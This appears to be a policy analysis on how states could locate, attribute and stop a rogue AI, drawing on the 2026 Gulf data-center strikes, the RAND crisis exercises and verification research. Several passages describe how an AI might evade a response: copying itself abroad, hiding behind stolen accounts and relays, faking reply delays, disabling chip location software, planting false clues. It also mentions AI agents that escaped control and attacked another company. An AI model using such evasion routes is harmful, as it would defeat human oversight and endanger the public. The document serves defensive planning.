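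Much of this software belongs to private companies. In 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the systems of contractors for U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American forces, at least 20 times in a year. The command knew of only two of those break-ins. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk. Its staff kept most of the cargo moving by working manually, but they took ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which is all the time NATO's first tier of forces has to get ready.

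Old equipment is not always safer than newer equipment. In August 2023 somebody stopped more than 20 trains in Poland, the main route for military aid to Ukraine, by broadcasting an emergency signal on an unencrypted railway radio frequency. The EU's planned digital system for transport permits should save days of paperwork, but officials would need another way to issue permits when the system is down.

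Armies can prepare to work without their networks. When Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur in 1973, Israeli radio was off the air for the holiday. Messengers fetched reservists from synagogues, and the stations resumed broadcasting to read out code words for each unit. Stewart expects European forces facing heavy Russian jamming to rely on cables, prepared orders and more freedom for junior commanders. The same preparations would help against an AI. A reservist who knows where to report if the phones fail can set out without a personal message, provided the government has a trustworthy way to announce that the emergency is real.

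## The attacks on data centers in the Gulf in March 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli bombing that had begun on 28 February. The Intercept calls these the first deliberate attacks on private data centers in the history of war. The attacks are the best evidence so far of what happens to computing services when explosives hit data centers, although Iran was not trying to stop an AI.

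### How two sites failed in 18 hours

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computers and storage. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, so a fire in one zone should not interrupt service for a customer who also uses another zone in the region. The UAE region has three zones, numbered 1 to 3.

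AWS described the failures in public notices as they happened. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduce them with times in UTC, four hours behind the UAE:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, about 12:30 | "Objects" hit a data center in UAE zone 2 and start a fire |
| 12:51 | AWS reports the first problems |
| 14:09 | AWS confirms that rented computers and databases in zone 2 are unavailable |
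| 2 March, 05:56 | AWS reports errors in one Bahrain zone |
| 05:59 | AWS reports new problems in the UAE, which turn out to be in zone 3 |
| 06:46 | Customers can no longer start new machines anywhere in the UAE region |
| 3 March, 00:19 | AWS says that drones caused the damage |

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts both UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March, but AWS's log records the first impact in the late afternoon, local time, and the trouble in zone 3 the next morning.

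The drones caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. In zone 2, however, the fire department shut off the power, including the generators. Five hours after the impact, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn it back on. A data center can run for days on its generators after losing the grid, so the firefighters' decision may have done as much to stop the computers as the explosion did.

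AWS coped fairly well with the loss of zone 2. Within three hours it had moved most services to the other zones, and S3, its main storage service, worked normally. Some functions for assigning network addresses failed across the region. Engineers repaired them by about 02:00, but zone 3 failed four hours later.

After that, S3 and a widely used database service returned errors at high rates. The website and command tools that customers use to control their machines did too, which made it harder for customers to move their work elsewhere. AWS eventually listed more than 100 affected services, including Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models. Zone 1 kept running, and machines already switched on there were largely unaffected.

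The disruption was local, unlike software faults that have taken down cloud services around the world, Fortune (2026) noted.

### Why the backups failed

AWS designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone. A simplified example shows why losing two is much worse. Suppose a file consists of the numbers 5 and 3. One zone stores the 5, another stores the 3, and the last stores their sum, 8. If one zone burns down, the other two numbers are enough to work out the missing one. If two burn down, only one number is left and the file is lost. Amazon's real method is more elaborate but has a similar limit. The scheme in the example is cheaper than keeping a full copy in every zone, because it needs storage for one and a half times the data instead of three times.

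The design also depends on zones failing independently. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of a long failure in a given year, the chance of losing at least two of three in the same year would be 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, which is less than once in 3,000 years. In a war, the failures are not independent because an attacker chooses the targets. AWS builds the zones of a region within about 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them quickly, which also puts them all within reach of the same drones.

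A backup in a distant region would have survived. But customers have to arrange their own remote backups, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out, and some must keep their data in a particular country.

### Moving out and rebuilding

On 2 March AWS advised its customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Many local companies recovered quickly. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery app Talabat were working again after outages or slow service. EnterpriseAM had moved its own website to another region and restored missing data by hand from its office computers.

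Nearby backups were less useful. On 2 March, the software company Kong tried to move its Middle East service to undamaged zones in Bahrain, but critical AWS services there were not responding, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By that evening, Kong had a read-only version running.

Customers in Bahrain had more time, because at first they lost only one zone. Amazon confirmed in a statement, quoted in eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations*, that drones disrupted the region again later in the month. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by an AWS customer, records trouble in a second Bahrain zone by 24 March. AWS dates the disruption of that zone to April, in a notice copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, and says it made the whole region unavailable.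 Most customers had left by then. *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB, warned those who remained that they could no longer move, back up or restore databases in Bahrain.

AWS kept lengthening its repair estimate for the UAE. On the first afternoon it expected recovery to take hours, on 2 March at least a day, and on 30 April several months. On 15 September it gave up on restoring the data held only in zone 2. It also gave up on restoring everything held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand", according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In mid-November AWS still listed the UAE region as disrupted.

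Most customers nevertheless had their systems working again elsewhere, according to the September notice from AWS quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Much of the software that had run in the buildings was back within days, although the drones put the buildings out of service for more than eight months.

### The strike on Bank Sepah

On 11 March a missile hit a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's data center. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that the strike destroyed a "digital security center", but a semi-official Iranian agency, quoted in CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026), described the building as administrative.

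It is also unclear how much the missile achieved. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says that the strike disrupted salary payments to the military. But an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank the day before, according to The Jerusalem Post. Online banking was still down when the missile landed, so the bank might have missed the payments anyway.

Iran responded with threats, and on the same day a news outlet close to its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in four countries, including facilities of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point.

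### Buildings that cannot move and software that can

Vogt and Kollars explain in their Modern War Institute analysis that data centers are attractive targets because they are large, expensive and fixed in place, and because they depend on local power, water and data cables, which an attacker can also hit. Iran did not need to use a bunker-busting bomb or destroy the servers to cause disruption. CSIS rated the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

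Measured with the six steps of the response chain, the attack on zone 2 looks like this:

| Step | Iranian strike on UAE zone 2 |
|---|---|
| Detection | None needed, since Iran was already at war |
| Identification | Time unknown, but the building was large and did not move |
| Decision and preparation | At most about a day and a half after the war began, plus any earlier planning |
| Travel | Probably one to a few hours, since Shahed drones fly at roughly 180 kilometers an hour |
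| Effect | Zone unavailable within about 100 minutes, still not restored in November |

Iran's aim made its targets easy to identify. It wanted to punish American companies and, according to Iranian state television, to draw attention to their support for the enemy's military. Almost any large Amazon building would have suited that aim, but a government trying to stop a rogue AI would need to identify the specific building where that AI was running.

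It would also have to hit every such building before the AI could copy itself elsewhere. Zones 2 and 3 failed more than 17 hours apart. A 500-gigabyte model file takes less than seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so an AI that noticed the loss of zone 2 could have copied itself abroad more than 150 times before zone 3 failed. An AI that had already stored a copy in Europe would not have needed to send one.

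A stored copy of an AI cannot run until someone, or the AI itself, finds chips for it. Vogt and Kollars write that a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, so an AI that has lost its data center cannot move into just any data hall with free space. Suitable halls are mostly full. Justin Copie, whose company resells AWS services, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is.

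How much a strike achieves therefore depends on whether the AI is still being trained or is already in use. Training the largest models can take more than 100,000 chips working together, and few sites have that many. Bombing one of them could delay a training run by months even if every file survived. A finished model needs far fewer chips and may already be running in several countries, so a strike on one data center would do little to stop it.

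### When the law allows an attack on a shared data center

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian ones, which armed forces may not attack, and military objectives, which they may. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified that addition, but most lawyers regard the definition as binding on everyone.

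Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that under the dominant view, a real contribution to military action can turn the whole building into a military objective. But the usual limit on harm to civilians still applies. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in an article quoted by The Intercept that an attacker that can hit the hall with the military's servers without hitting the rest must do so.

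Bank Sepah is a hard case under these tests. Paying soldiers helps an army keep fighting, but only indirectly, and the bank also holds ordinary Iranians' accounts. The United States takes the broad view that an object that sustains an enemy's war effort can be a target, but many other governments and lawyers disagree.

The tests apply to present circumstances. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, considered an Amazon data center in Indiana that Anthropic used to build Claude, the AI model inside the Maven targeting software. He thinks the site could be a lawful target if it is currently training the model for military use, but not merely because it did so in the past.

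Outsiders can rarely find out what a server is doing at a given moment. One machine may run programs for several customers, many of whom encrypt their data. The cloud company knows who pays for which machine but often not what the customer does with it. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they would not be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud. It is still unclear whether the data centers that Iran hit did any military work.

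Some buildings are easier to judge. Microsoft runs two cloud regions that only the Pentagon may use, with data centers in Iowa and Virginia.

The losses in the Gulf should also change how planners estimate civilian harm. They usually count the people likely to be near the blast, which for a data center at night may be a dozen technicians. But a strike can destroy records that exist nowhere else and interrupt payments across a country. Lawyers disagree on whether the law protects data as it does physical property, but a planner who left out lost records and interrupted payments would have badly underestimated the harm to civilians from the Gulf attacks.

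These rules apply in armed conflict, and it is doubtful that an AI acting on its own can be a party to one. If the rules did apply, the AI's use of a building might well make the building a military objective, but the attacker would have to show that the AI was there at the time of the strike.

### Proposals to plan strikes on a rival's AI project

A year before the attacks in the Gulf, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that states would and should threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that built superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals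 would therefore try to stop a country that came close to building it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage". They believe the major AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race ahead.

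They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by insiders or hackers who quietly spoil a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on the data center's power or cooling.
4. Physical attacks on the data center.
5. Threats against other things the rival values, up to wider hostilities.

They expect physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because a state can do enough damage with the milder options. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to describe the ladder to each other, build large data centers far from cities, and agree on inspections so that nobody sabotages ordinary commercial AI by mistake.

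*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests military strikes on Chinese data centers to prevent China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The OECD summary also says that many critics called the idea reckless. An AI wrote the summary, which is a few sentences long, so it is weak evidence of how firmly Stokes recommends strikes or under what conditions.

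The attacks in the Gulf support the claim that data centers are easy to damage. Iran disabled two of three zones with drones, although the company running them had planned carefully for accidents. But those data centers were in small countries close to Iran. The largest American and Chinese data centers are mostly on home territory, which Vogt and Kollars think protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

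### Escalation, hidden sites and verification

A strike on the Chinese or American mainland would be an attack on a nuclear power. The country under attack could not be sure that the missiles were aimed only at a data center, and it would be under pressure to retaliate either way. Suppose p is the probability that the rival's project is about to cause a catastrophe, s is the probability that a strike would prevent it, B is the harm of the catastrophe, and C is the expected harm from the strike, including the risk of war. The strike makes sense only if p × s × B > C. If p is 50 percent and s is 40 percent, the harm of the catastrophe has to be more than five times the expected harm from the strike.

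Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that everyone recognizes the event that triggers retaliation. Progress in AI is gradual, and no obvious event marks the point when a project becomes dangerous. A government could strike years too early because of an exaggerated intelligence report, or wait so long for better evidence that the rival finishes. Announcing a threshold in advance would help, but a rival could stay just below it or lie about having crossed it.

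Hidden sites lower s. The largest AI campuses are now almost impossible to hide. Vogt and Kollars list an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline, and satellites can see power plants of that size. But a credible threat of strikes gives states a reason to spread their chips over smaller sites or put them underground. The UAE is considering underground data centers after the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The United States spent 15 years preparing to attack Fordo, a site inside a mountain. Burying a large data center would be slow and expensive, mainly because of the heat it produces, so this objection will probably become stronger over time.

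Verification is difficult both before and after a strike. Before a strike, the attacker has to know that the rival is training a dangerous system rather than, for example, a weather model. This would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data center, and states are reluctant to show their most valuable technology to a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using AI to carry out inspections and report only whether the other side is keeping to the agreement, but both governments would have to trust the software.

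After a strike, the attacker has to know whether the project has stopped. Iran could read on Amazon's public status page that the zones had failed, but a secret military project would not publish that information. Even Amazon, with full access to its own buildings, took six and a half months to establish that it could not recover the data in zone 2. An attacker that could not inspect the damage would find it much harder to know whether the model files had survived, and could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

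RAND has proposed that countries prepare to survive the transition to advanced AI instead of attacking the projects that bring it about. A country that did this would try to ensure it could survive a rival's success. It might keep nuclear forces that a more capable opponent could not disarm, harden its networks, and practice running power grids by hand. These measures provoke nobody and would still be useful if the intelligence about the rival were wrong. They fail if the first superintelligence gives its owner an advantage that no preparation can offset, or if it escapes control and is too capable for anyone to withstand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about those two cases, so their disagreement with RAND is largely about how likely the cases are.

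### How much such plans would help against a rogue AI

The strike proposals concern projects that a rival government wants to protect. If an AI went rogue, the data center's owner and the host government would often want to stop it too, and could shut the site down without explosives. Even if the AI were running in China, the authorities there might already be trying to cut it off. An American missile would then hit people who were also trying to stop the AI, and the Chinese government could easily mistake the strike for an attempt to set back Chinese AI.

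Advance planning would still save time at known sites. In the earlier invented example, a response took 12 hours when the air base began arming its aircraft at the first alarm. Suppose that 2 of the 6 hours of identification went on finding the right building and the equipment to hit, and that ministers spent 2 of their 3 hours on legal questions they could have settled beforehand. Doing this work in advance makes the data center a deliberate target and shortens the response to 8 hours:

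| Step | No plan | Plan for a known site |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Identification | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Decision | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Preparation | 4 hours, during the two steps above | 4 hours, during the two steps above |
| Travel and effect | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 12 hours | 8 hours |

If the threat doubled every 4 hours, the plan would halve it. But an AI still confined to the known site may not be growing at all. Once it has moved to rented servers, armed forces would again have to spend the two hours finding the right building, probably many times over.

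The remaining four hours of identification would be spent establishing that an AI is in control, rather than a human intruder or a software fault. A list of addresses would not shorten this step, but planners could agree in advance on what evidence would be enough and which of the developer's engineers to call, and they could test the arrangement in exercises. They would need the developer's cooperation, which a government planning to strike a rival's data center cannot expect.

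The most useful plan for a domestic site would therefore be for shutting it down rather than striking it. It would record where the power and network cables enter, how to stop the generators, which tenants need warning, and who can authorize a shutdown at night. Firefighters in the UAE cut off both the grid and the generators while a building was burning. A crew that had rehearsed with the site's engineers could do the same before anyone fired a missile.

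## Finding out who is attacking and from where

A plan for a known data center can save hours, but only once officials know that an AI is behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise that RAND staged in 2025. The players did not know that an AI was behind a deadly cyberattack, and their plans depended on whom they blamed for it.

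### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND held the four two-hour runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries. The players discuss who did it and what the president should do. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

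Some players had held the kind of job they were playing, but most had not:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players in RAND's exercises were researchers, and nine of the twelve in the third run were junior researchers. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the players may have suspected a rogue AI sooner than a typical cabinet would. The team also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and its analysts picked out the main issues from written notes without counting how many players favored each option. The exercises are a good source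 of ideas about what officials would want to know, but they cannot show what a real government would choose or whether its choice would work.

Later exercises relied more on officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same method, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

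| Step | Robot Insurgency exercises |
|---|---|
| Detection | Immediate, since people died and services failed |
| Identification | One game week to learn that AI agents did it, fixed in advance by the designers |
| Decision | Two discussions within a two-hour session, each ending in advice to the president |
| Preparation, travel and effect | Not played |

The script set the week shown in the table. The players did not investigate, and at the start of the second turn they received a definite answer, which real investigators often lack. In May 2017, the WannaCry computer worm disrupted British hospitals and many companies. About a month later, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea with moderate confidence. The White House did not publicly blame North Korea until December. Even OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents in July 2026.

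### Why the players needed a culprit

If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

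A president could not easily do all of this, because mobilizing forces against China would make it very hard to ask Chinese officials on the same day for help with their country's networks. If the mobilization turned out to be a mistake, the agents would have had more time to spread, and the Chinese government would have good reason to distrust the next American message.

American officials faced a milder version of this problem in February 1998, when hackers broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Some of the attack traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within about a month, investigators had found two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them.

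An attacker can also plant false clues. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that seemed to come from a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged the part of the malware that pointed to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

A clue is weaker evidence if another attacker might have forged it. Suppose, for example, that investigators think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack, and then find comments in Chinese in the attack code. If such comments appear in 60 percent of Chinese attacks and 5 percent of attacks by an AI, the chance that China did it rises to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92 percent. But if an AI would plant such comments in 40 percent of its attacks, the chance rises only to 0.60/(0.60 +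 0.40), or 60 percent.

The players worried about further attacks while they waited for better evidence. Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty pushed the players toward more aggressive and preventive measures. During an investigation that takes a week, the pressure to act therefore grows before the investigation is finished.

### Steps that suit any attacker, and the missing lists

The players thought some measures made sense no matter who was responsible: strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

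Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, which slightly overstates how safe they are. Strengthening defenses and making plans do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but isolating a data center cuts off all its customers. The players knew that their emergency measures could do serious economic damage, but they had no estimates of it and asked for some.

They also lacked the lists needed for a targeted shutdown. They did not know which robots and control systems were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch off only the dangerous ones. When they asked which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list names whole industries, such as energy and health care, so an engineer could not use it to work out which systems to disconnect.

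The players also lacked plans, and wanted prepared procedures for shutting down infrastructure without endangering the people who depend on it, for contacting other governments, and for informing the public. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players also wanted rules of engagement for an AI opponent, since existing rules assume that people or states are responsible.

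Much of this work would depend on companies. Many robots come from foreign manufacturers, so American officials would need those companies' cooperation to shut the robots down. Some players suggested physical off switches, because an AI that controls a machine's software could ignore a command to stop. In two runs, players also raised security and civil rights concerns, because whoever controls such switches could misuse them.

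### From a culprit to an address

The news in the second turn identifies the attacker, but soldiers or police would still need locations. The precision they need depends on the response. A cloud company can close an account without any official knowing which building the servers are in. Police need the building and preferably the room. A missile crew needs coordinates, and someone has to confirm that the AI is still there. A government that wants to punish a foreign state needs to know who is responsible, but it may not need the location of a single machine.

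Investigators usually trace commands backward from the victim:

1. The victim's logs show which internet address sent a command and when.
2. A public register shows which company holds that address.
3. The company looks up which customer and which machine were using it at that moment. Addresses change hands, so a clock that is a few minutes off can point to the wrong customer.
4. If the machine was only relaying commands, investigators find out where those came from and return to step 2.
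5. Engineers check whether the last machine is actually running the AI.

The fifth step can be quick if the machine has no AI chips, because a machine without them is probably a relay, like the rented server that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Cloud companies | Which machine and building an account used | The account may be stolen |
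| Payment data | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Servers that the same money rented elsewhere | The payer may be another victim |
| Network logs | Victims, internet providers and cloud companies | Where commands and copied files went | Some companies keep logs for only a few days |
| Power use | Utilities and site operators | Whether machines are working hard | Ordinary computing uses power too |

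No single record is enough to locate the AI. Payment data might show that one stolen card pays for servers at four cloud companies, and each company's records would then show where those servers are. Network logs might show a file of several hundred gigabytes going from one of those servers to a fifth company, but the file could be a copy of the AI or someone's video archive.

### How an AI could slow the search

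Rented servers are fairly easy to trace if the cloud company helps, because it knows which machines each customer uses. It is harder to tell which customer is the attacker, because an AI that rents a few servers to process data looks much like a small company doing the same thing. If the AI uses a stolen account, it also has a real customer's name, payment history and usual place of business. Investigators who phone the account's owner may lose hours before they learn that the owner knows nothing about the activity.

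Companies also need a legal basis for handing over records. US law lets a provider do so voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Requests between governments are far slower. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer one. European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 let a court or prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

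Eight hours is fast for a court order, but the AI might have moved by then. If it leaves each server at random, after an average stay of m hours, the share of addresses still correct after L hours is e^(−L/m). After eight hours, 72 percent of the addresses are still correct if the average stay is 24 hours, but only 26 percent if it is six hours.

If the AI has copies in several countries, investigators can send all their requests at the same time, but they won't have a complete list of locations until the last provider replies. If 29 of 30 providers answer within eight hours and the last takes ten days, the government has 29 locations on the first day but cannot rule out another copy at the thirtieth provider. It could act on the 29 immediately, but that might warn the AI at the thirtieth.

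### Locating large and hidden data centers

Researchers can find the largest data centers without asking anyone for records. The research group Epoch AI has published a database of them since November 2025, based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its researchers count the fans and cooling units outside a building, estimate how much heat these can remove, and calculate from that how much computing equipment could run inside. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 150-megawatt site could support about 100,000 chips. When the database opened, it covered roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

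This method works because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. However, a finished model may fit on a single server with eight AI chips. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1/15,000 of the power used by a 150-megawatt data center, which is far too little for a satellite or the power company to detect.

Heat and power use can also mislead. In May 2021, police in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a police drone had detected a strong heat source. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity.

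*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to check whether a country is running an AI project it has promised not to run. Satellites, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need no permission from that country, whereas inspections do. The paper also describes how a state might evade each method. These methods are better suited to finding a large hidden site over months than a small copy of an AI system within hours.

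Measuring how long a machine takes to reply is a much faster way to locate it. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a signal takes 4 milliseconds to go there and back, the machine is at most 400 kilometers away. Each measurement gives a circle, and the machine must be where the circles from several places overlap. An AI can delay its replies to make the circles larger, or send its traffic through a relay so that investigators measure the distance to the relay instead.

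*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes that chips sign their replies with a secret key, so that a relay cannot answer in their place. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software that uses reply delays to estimate which country a chip is in. This would help investigators decide which government to call, but it would be too imprecise for targeting a missile at a building. An AI that controlled the server could also try to switch the software off, though if the software normally reports on a regular schedule, missing reports would be a clue that this had happened.

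### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

AI tools can speed up identification, but they can also make a mistaken one look like a finding. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false and had been prepared using AI, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

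According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst who prepared an intelligence report with the help of AI misidentified a ship's cargo. American forces had already begun preparing to intercept the ship, and they came close to boarding it.

CNN based the story on four anonymous sources. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), published by the shipping news site gCaptain, and articles from other outlets repeat CNN's account, so they are not independent confirmation.

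The forces had a ship to look for, so the mistake was about what it carried. In the missile strike on the school in Minab, it came from an old database entry. A report on a rogue AI could go wrong in either way, by giving the wrong building or by mistaking ordinary software in the right building for the AI.

Boarding a ship at least gives the crew a chance to show what is in the hold. But stopping a Chinese vessel by force during a war in the region could have caused a crisis even if the Americans had found nothing and let it go.

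### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Players in all four RAND runs wanted a back channel to China that both governments had set up and tested before a crisis. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out the dispute over American limits on chip exports.

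The two governments announced an agreement within a week, after a summit in Washington. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, the White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if one side mistook a rogue AI's attack for an attack by the other side.

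EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported that Bessent spoke on 10 November of rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, the US and Chinese governments had still not said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

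After the presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that military decisions involving AI should also involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). Such an understanding might keep either side from retaliating automatically, but it does not give the officials on duty a procedure for sending or checking a warning.

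The hotline agreement that Washington and Moscow reached in June 1963 specified teleprinters at both ends and a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Specifying some of these details would be useful again, since players in one run of a RAND game expected a rogue AI to have compromised ordinary telephone and data networks.

A hotline also helps only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A government that had lost control of an AI might be just as reluctant to talk, because a useful warning would reveal what the AI can do and how it escaped.

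If both sides used the channel, it could make identification much faster. If Washington told Beijing that an escaped AI came from an American company and listed the addresses and accounts it was using, Chinese officials could begin checking within minutes, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the message. A government can also share only what it knows, so in July 2026 Washington would have had nothing to send until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own.

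## Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

Even a complete list of addresses would be of limited use if an AI were running on thousands of machines in dozens of countries and adding more every hour, because police and cloud companies would be shutting them down one at a time. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could act against all the machines at once. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND who also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercises, considers three ways to do it: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he complains that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

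### What the paper assumes

The scenario begins late in the response chain, after officials have concluded that an AI is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe for people in general and for the US government. The AI has spread across the world or is about to. The United States has to act alone and at short notice because there is no time for long negotiations with other countries.

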